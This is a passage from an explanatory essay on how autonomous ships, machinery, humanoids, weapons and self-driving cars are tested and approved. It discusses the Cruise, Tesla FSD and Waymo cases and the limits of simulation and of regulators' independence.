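The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, is responsible for approving it. Private organisations called *classification societies*, such as DNV in Norway, do much of the technical checking by assessing ship designs and inspecting ships. For an autonomous ship, they look at its intended operation, risk analysis and tests, and can refuse the certificate the owner needs.

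The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been writing a code for autonomous ships. It planned a voluntary version for May 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in January 2032. For now, oversight depends largely on the flag state and the classification society.

Simulation plays a large role in testing autonomous ships because staging near-collisions between real cargo ships is dangerous. DNV's guidance for autonomous ships accepts simulator tests of navigation, and a separate DNV document covers how to check the simulation models. A classification society that follows these documents would want evidence that the ships in Sitorus and colleagues' simulations turn and slow down like the real ones, in addition to the collisions the simulations produced. The documents come from one society and are not a worldwide rule.

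### Machinery and humanoids

Most warehouse robots in the EU count as machinery. The 2006 directive applies until 20 January 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces it. Manufacturers assess many types of machine themselves, but under the new regulation a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has designated, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It must also assess such systems when they are built into a machine.

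Whether a robot needs outside assessment under this rule depends on what its learning system does. A neural network that detects people and triggers a warehouse robot's protective stop may need one, while a network that only chooses the route may not if a conventional laser scanner stops the robot near people. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. A narrow interpretation would exclude many of the networks now in robots, even though they can fail to recognise a person just as easily as networks that keep learning.

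The notified body can examine the design and a sample machine, or assess the manufacturer's full quality system. If a machine requires a certificate from the notified body, the manufacturer can't legally sell it without one. For autonomous machinery whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe the data and the development, testing and validation processes. The regulation sets no particular accuracy requirement for simulation. The file stays confidential, and customers get a declaration that the machine complies.

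Humanoids sold in the EU as machinery fall under the same law, but there is no finished safety standard for them yet. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Existing industrial-robot standards fit humanoids badly because cutting the power, normally a safe response, can make the robot fall on someone. There is no settled rule on how far simulated falls can replace physical ones. An assessor can draw useful questions from a draft standard but can't use it to refuse a robot.

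### Weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before formal development and again before use, and can refuse approval at either point. Some types are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences for ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

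The directive requires verification, validation and testing under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. Changes to a weapon can require new tests. The directive does not specify how much of the testing can be simulated, but a separate instruction, 5000.61, requires the department's models and simulations to be verified, validated and accredited for their intended use. Simulation matters here because nobody can safely stage many of the situations in which an autonomous weapon might attack the wrong target.

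All these reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. The public can read the directive but usually not the test results.

### The regimes side by side

The power to refuse matters most when the outside body uses it before the robot meets the public and has seen evidence that it can question. Few regimes combine these fully:

| Regime | Who tests | Who checks, and when | Role of simulation | What is published |
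|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for road vehicles | Manufacturer | NHTSA, mostly after release; before it for exemptions | No federal conditions | Crash reports, recalls, exemption decisions |
| California | Developer | State agencies, before each type of permit | No set accuracy standard | Permit holders and collision reports |
| Britain, once the full scheme starts | Developer | Government, before and during use | Not settled in the Act | Yearly reports on safety performance |
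| China's national pilot | Manufacturer and test organisations | Ministries, before limited use | Required alongside track and road tests | Approved models and main restrictions |
| Singapore | Developer and test centre | Transport authority, at each stage | No general conditions in the trial rules | Announcements of trials and services |
| EU drones under SORA | Operator and drone maker | Aviation authority, before higher-risk flights | Accepted if the simulated environment is valid | The method, but few test results |
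| Autonomous ships | Developer and shipyard | Flag state and classification society, before and during service | Depends on the society; DNV has guidance | Class certificates, but few test results |
| EU machinery from January 2027 | Manufacturer | Notified body for listed safety functions, before sale | No specific accuracy rule | Declaration that the machine complies |
| Humanoid standard in development | Manufacturer | No separate approval body | Not settled | Only the finished standard |
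| US autonomous weapons | Military and contractors | Senior defence officials, before development and use | Models need accreditation | The directive, but few test results |
| UL 4600 audit | Developer | Auditor, whenever the developer chooses | Accepted with a justification | Whatever the developer releases |

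## How independent are the checks, and what have they missed?

Even an outside body that can refuse to approve a robot relies mostly on evidence from the robot's manufacturer. The manufacturer often also picks the assessor, keeps the detailed analysis on site, and knows roughly which tests the authority will run. Defenders of the system have an answer to each of these objections, but only some of their answers are well supported by evidence.

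### When the company controls the evidence

Nobody else could produce most of this evidence, since an authority can't run millions of simulations of every vehicle it approves. The usual safeguard is for the authority to check a sample, which is much better at catching general carelessness than at catching a single omission.

Reports from robots in service add real events to the evidence, but the manufacturer usually writes these reports too, and its equipment can distort them. In a letter about Tesla's crash data, Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the car's communication system, so that the company receives no automatic report. The worst crashes are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data, even if everyone at the company is honest.

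The best-known case of incomplete disclosure involves Cruise, which was General Motors' self-driving taxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video Cruise had shown it ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had interfered in some meetings, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's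 driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

Exponent, an engineering firm that also worked for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and pulled over, which was its response to side collisions. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, test driving would probably never have exposed the fault, but a designed scenario could have.

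Cruise's earlier tests of this situation are not public, so any link to simulation is inference. Perhaps its simulated runs ended at impact and no pass rule covered the next ten seconds, in which case the scenarios would need to be extended. Or perhaps Cruise did test those seconds, but in a simulator that gave the software a more accurate point of impact than the real sensors did, in which case the simulator would need to be fixed.

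### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A manufacturer can apply for EU approval in any member state, and it usually chooses and pays the technical service that does the testing. A technical service known for being strict may therefore lose customers.

Accreditation is the standard reply to doubts about an assessor's independence. Governments are supposed to check that a technical service is competent and independent before they designate it. Accreditation is good evidence that an assessor knows how to run a braking test, but it doesn't change who pays the assessor. The European Commission can also test vehicles itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

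The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories in that group then polluted less.

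The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are harder to copy for robots, because a second auditor can measure the same chimney but two competent assessors can disagree in good faith about a safety case. Random assignment would be easier to adopt. A government could charge the shuttle's manufacturer a standard fee and pick the technical service at random from a list of qualified ones. Few organisations can assess driving software, so the list might be short, and some of them may already have consulted for the manufacturer.

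### Secret analysis and the Tesla dispute

The argument for keeping a manufacturer's hazard analysis and detailed test results confidential is that a company will be more candid if its competitors can't read its list of known weaknesses. That is plausible, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from catching the assessor's mistakes.

This became a public argument in 2026 because of how regulators handled Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so a human has to watch the road and remains responsible for the car. The case therefore shows how regulators handle a company's evidence, but it doesn't show how well simulation performs.

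The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) summarises the findings. Tesla and its executives had claimed that FSD was up to ten times safer than a human driver, and Reuters found several invalid comparisons behind the claim. On one slide, Tesla told regulators that cars using FSD could travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. According to the researchers, this claim assumed an imaginary country where every vehicle had been replaced by a Tesla with FSD that was at least seven times safer.

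The Dutch regulator RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data. It said it had relied partly on Tesla's data and had also done independent tests, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). It added that about 40,000 Teslas with driver assistance had driven roughly 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads without significant incidents.

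That distance, about 15 million miles, is too short to show much about safety. Average American drivers would cause 0.16 deaths over it at the 2013 rate. Even if the Teslas had three times that death rate, there would probably have been no deaths yet. Human drivers were also there to correct the system's mistakes, so the record reflects the driver and the system together.

RDW gave Reuters a slightly different account. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW said it had not relied on Tesla's statistics and had done extensive testing of its own on closed tracks and public roads. Both accounts could be true if RDW used Tesla's engineering data and ignored its crash comparisons. Outsiders can't check, because RDW will not explain how it measured performance or why it concluded the system is safe. It told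 Reuters that publishing such details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had been pressing RDW for confidentiality since late 2024.

Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much, and they have a point. RDW could publish its test conditions, pass rules and number of failures without revealing how the software works. RDW may still have tested FSD very well, and nothing in the dispute proves that FSD is unsafe. Avenoso (2026), who heads the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety campaign group, had already argued in March that Europe was letting these systems onto its roads without a matching change in how it monitors safety (*Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*).

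### Training for the test

Publishing scenarios in advance lets manufacturers prepare for them, which is partly the intention. A developer that practises with pedestrians behind vans should produce a car that handles them better. This becomes a problem when the car improves only at the published speeds and distances.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an extreme example of a product fitted to its test. Until 2015, the company sold them with software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Researchers in the United States exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and the EU later made on-road emissions tests part of approval. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but driving software can become too closely fitted to known tests without anyone intending it, because engineers keep the changes that raise the score.

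The first defence is for the authority to choose the values. If the shuttle's software works at all the published values but fails in 10% of the combinations the authority can choose, five combinations picked at random have a 41% chance of including a failure. Reaching 90% takes 22 combinations, which is a lot of track time for one scenario. Virtual tests would be much cheaper, but the authority would then depend on a simulator that the manufacturer probably supplied.

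Withheld scenarios go further, because the manufacturer doesn't know the situation in advance. But they soon stop being secret. Once the shuttle has failed one, its engineers know about it, and a technical service that works for several manufacturers may find it hard to keep the scenario from the others. An authority can avoid this by publishing the ranges and having a computer draw new values from them on the day of the test.

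A new draw of test values could also measure how much tuning has taken place. If the published values were drawn at random from the same ranges, the new tests should be about equally hard. A shuttle that passes 100 of 100 published tests but only 85 of 100 new ones has probably been tuned to the published ones. If it passes 97 of the new ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The emissions scandal is good evidence that less predictable tests can expose problems that a fixed test misses. For driverless vehicles, the argument that authorities should choose test values and withhold some scenarios from manufacturers still relies mostly on reasoning like this. Authorities could provide better evidence by publishing how often vehicles fail official tests after passing the manufacturer's own.

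### Waymo and the closed lanes

Real-world service is a check that no company can fully prepare for. Waymo's driverless taxis have the most useful record, partly because it includes impressive results and an embarrassing failure from the same year.

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, also found 68% fewer reported crashes, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives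 the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The institute counted different crashes from those in Waymo's 82% figure, so the two percentages don't contradict each other.

Meanwhile, Waymo's cars kept driving into roadworks. The first part of this timeline comes from Waymo's recall report to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The later figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and from Sataua.

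| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass closure signs on ramps and enter freeway roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving while it changes its procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars |
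| 1 October to 9 November | Waymo has 11 more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then pauses driverless freeway rides nationwide |
| Late November | News reports describe a recall of all 4,488 cars, with no final fix for the closed lanes |

The June software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in a work zone. California's DMV cited the recurrence after these corrections as one reason for the ban, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It also cited an incident in which a Waymo car seemed to try to get round police cars that were holding back traffic.

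Waymo said that the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so its injury-crash figure can be accurate without reflecting them. The figure is an average over a very large amount of driving, much of it on city streets with no lane closures. It also covers driving only through June, before the latest incidents. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo's vehicles and software keep changing, so older versions drove many of those miles.

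The DMV was right to take little comfort from the lack of collisions. If the 11 incidents were independent, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 24% chance of a collision in each, which is too high a risk for a road crew working behind cones.

It is harder to tell whether the June software helped. The recall report lists 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May, and there were 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. But the fleet had grown in between, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the reports don't include freeway miles. The fix didn't solve the problem, but it may have cut the incident rate substantially.

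#### What had Waymo tested?

Waymo had driven autonomously on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The recall report describes what the new software does and when Waymo installed it, but not how Waymo tested it. NHTSA doesn't have to approve such a fix before the company uses it.

Waymo probably had scenarios with closed lanes, given how much freeway experience it has. It may have tested closures that looked different from the ones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, or its simulated cones may have been too easy to detect. The simulations may even have produced the failure, but so rarely that the engineers accepted it. There isn't enough public information to tell which of these explanations is correct.

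Ordinary driving may not have exposed the fault earlier because incidents were rare. Waymo provides about half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is roughly one in 260,000 rides. A tester sampling rides at random would need about 780,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one incident. The rate per freeway ride must be higher, because most of Waymo's service area is city streets. A tester who simulated a few hundred closures with different cones, signs and traffic would have a much better chance, as long as the simulator reproduced the cones accurately.

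Besides the roadworks fault, Waymo has had to correct others in cars already carrying passengers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again before the bus had finished signalling them to wait. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it described cars that slowed for a flooded lane on a fast road but might not stop. The second of its November recalls concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed when it filed the recall. An expert with a list of road users and events could easily have written down all of these situations, so a longer list of scenarios would probably not have been enough. The difficulty is more likely to lie in details such as how an officer moves or how far apart the cones are.

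### Ambulances, fire engines and police

NHTSA expressed a similar view about emergencies on 8 July 2026, when its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of automated vehicles about a pattern of interference with first responders. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter did not identify the companies or any specific incident.

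In the letter, NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a weakness in a system that is working as designed. It added that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". A city fleet will meet ambulances and fire engines all the time, so NHTSA is effectively telling developers that they can't excuse a gap in their test scenarios by calling these situations edge cases.

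The letter is good evidence that the problem exists and has occurred more than once. It doesn't include the number of encounters, so it gives no failure rate. It also omits what each developer had tested, and because it names nobody, outsiders can't compare the incidents with any company's safety case. They can only infer that whatever tests the developers ran had not prevented the problem.

NHTSA asked to meet with developers by the end of the month, but a warning letter is a mild response from an agency that considers such vehicles a danger to the public. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that the US government was loosening its rules for automated vehicles at the same time. The two policies don't have to conflict, since removing an old requirement for windscreen wipers doesn't affect how a car behaves around fire engines. But until there is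 a federal test of how cars behave at emergency scenes, NHTSA will keep learning about these failures from the people the cars have blocked.

### Is the public part of the experiment?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, thinks the EU's approval process has the same problem, even though it comes before release. He argues that neither inspection nor laboratory tests can fully establish how an automated driving system will behave on real roads, and that the Commission's 2022 regulation addresses this in three ways. It confines the vehicle to an ODD. It tests the whole system's behaviour through scenarios, without trying to explain how each component works. It also extends testing onto public roads and into the period after sale, so that the line between testing and deployment disappears.

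Eriksson builds on Jenna Burrell's three reasons why algorithms are hard to understand: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and machine learning can produce systems too complex for anyone to follow. He adds that uncertainty also arises because some behaviour emerges only when the system interacts with an open, physical environment. An assessor with full access to Waymo's code and years of training might still not foresee what the car will do at a particular row of cones.

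He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release, and the public become subjects in an expanding experiment.

He is clearly right about the uncertainty. Kalra and Paddock's calculation also shows that no practical amount of testing before release can establish a very low death rate. His description of the public as experimental subjects is also hard to dismiss, because the road crew on a California freeway, unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, did not choose to take part. Still, some uncertainty would remain under any approval process, so his argument better supports limiting and supervising the experiment than refusing approval.

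#### The case for releasing robots in stages

Some faults will appear only in service, and staged deployment is meant to keep them small by starting with a few vehicles in easy conditions. NHTSA made its exemptions adjustable in this way because most automated driving operations change as the technology matures.

Waymo's experience supports part of this case. In May, the company restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes, and within six weeks it had new software on every car. In November, an outside authority stopped the freeway service while the cars kept operating in cities. Neither restriction required proof that Waymo's cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers. Reports from service are better supported by evidence than any of the other replies, because they have repeatedly exposed faults that pre-release tests missed or failed to prevent.

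But small early stages can miss a fault like this one. If the 11 autumn incidents came from a fleet of 4,488 cars, a trial of 100 similar cars would average about 0.25 incidents in the same 40 days. The chance of seeing none would be nearly four in five, and the first incident would take more than five months on average. Seeing none would be even more likely if incidents came in clusters, with several cars following each other into the same closure. Because all the cars run similar software, a fault that is unlikely to show up in a trial of 100 cars can appear every few days in a fleet of thousands.

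To learn more from the early stages, a company can send the 100 cars towards roadworks on purpose, with specialists behind the wheel, and count near misses as well as crashes. Just waiting would add little information. The company should also agree with the regulator beforehand on what would stop the expansion. For the shuttle, one entry into a closed road might be enough to halt expansion until the manufacturer has reproduced the event in simulation, repaired the software and shown the authority that the shuttle handles new closures correctly. The authority should choose some of those closures itself, because the engineers will already have tuned the repair to the one the shuttle entered.
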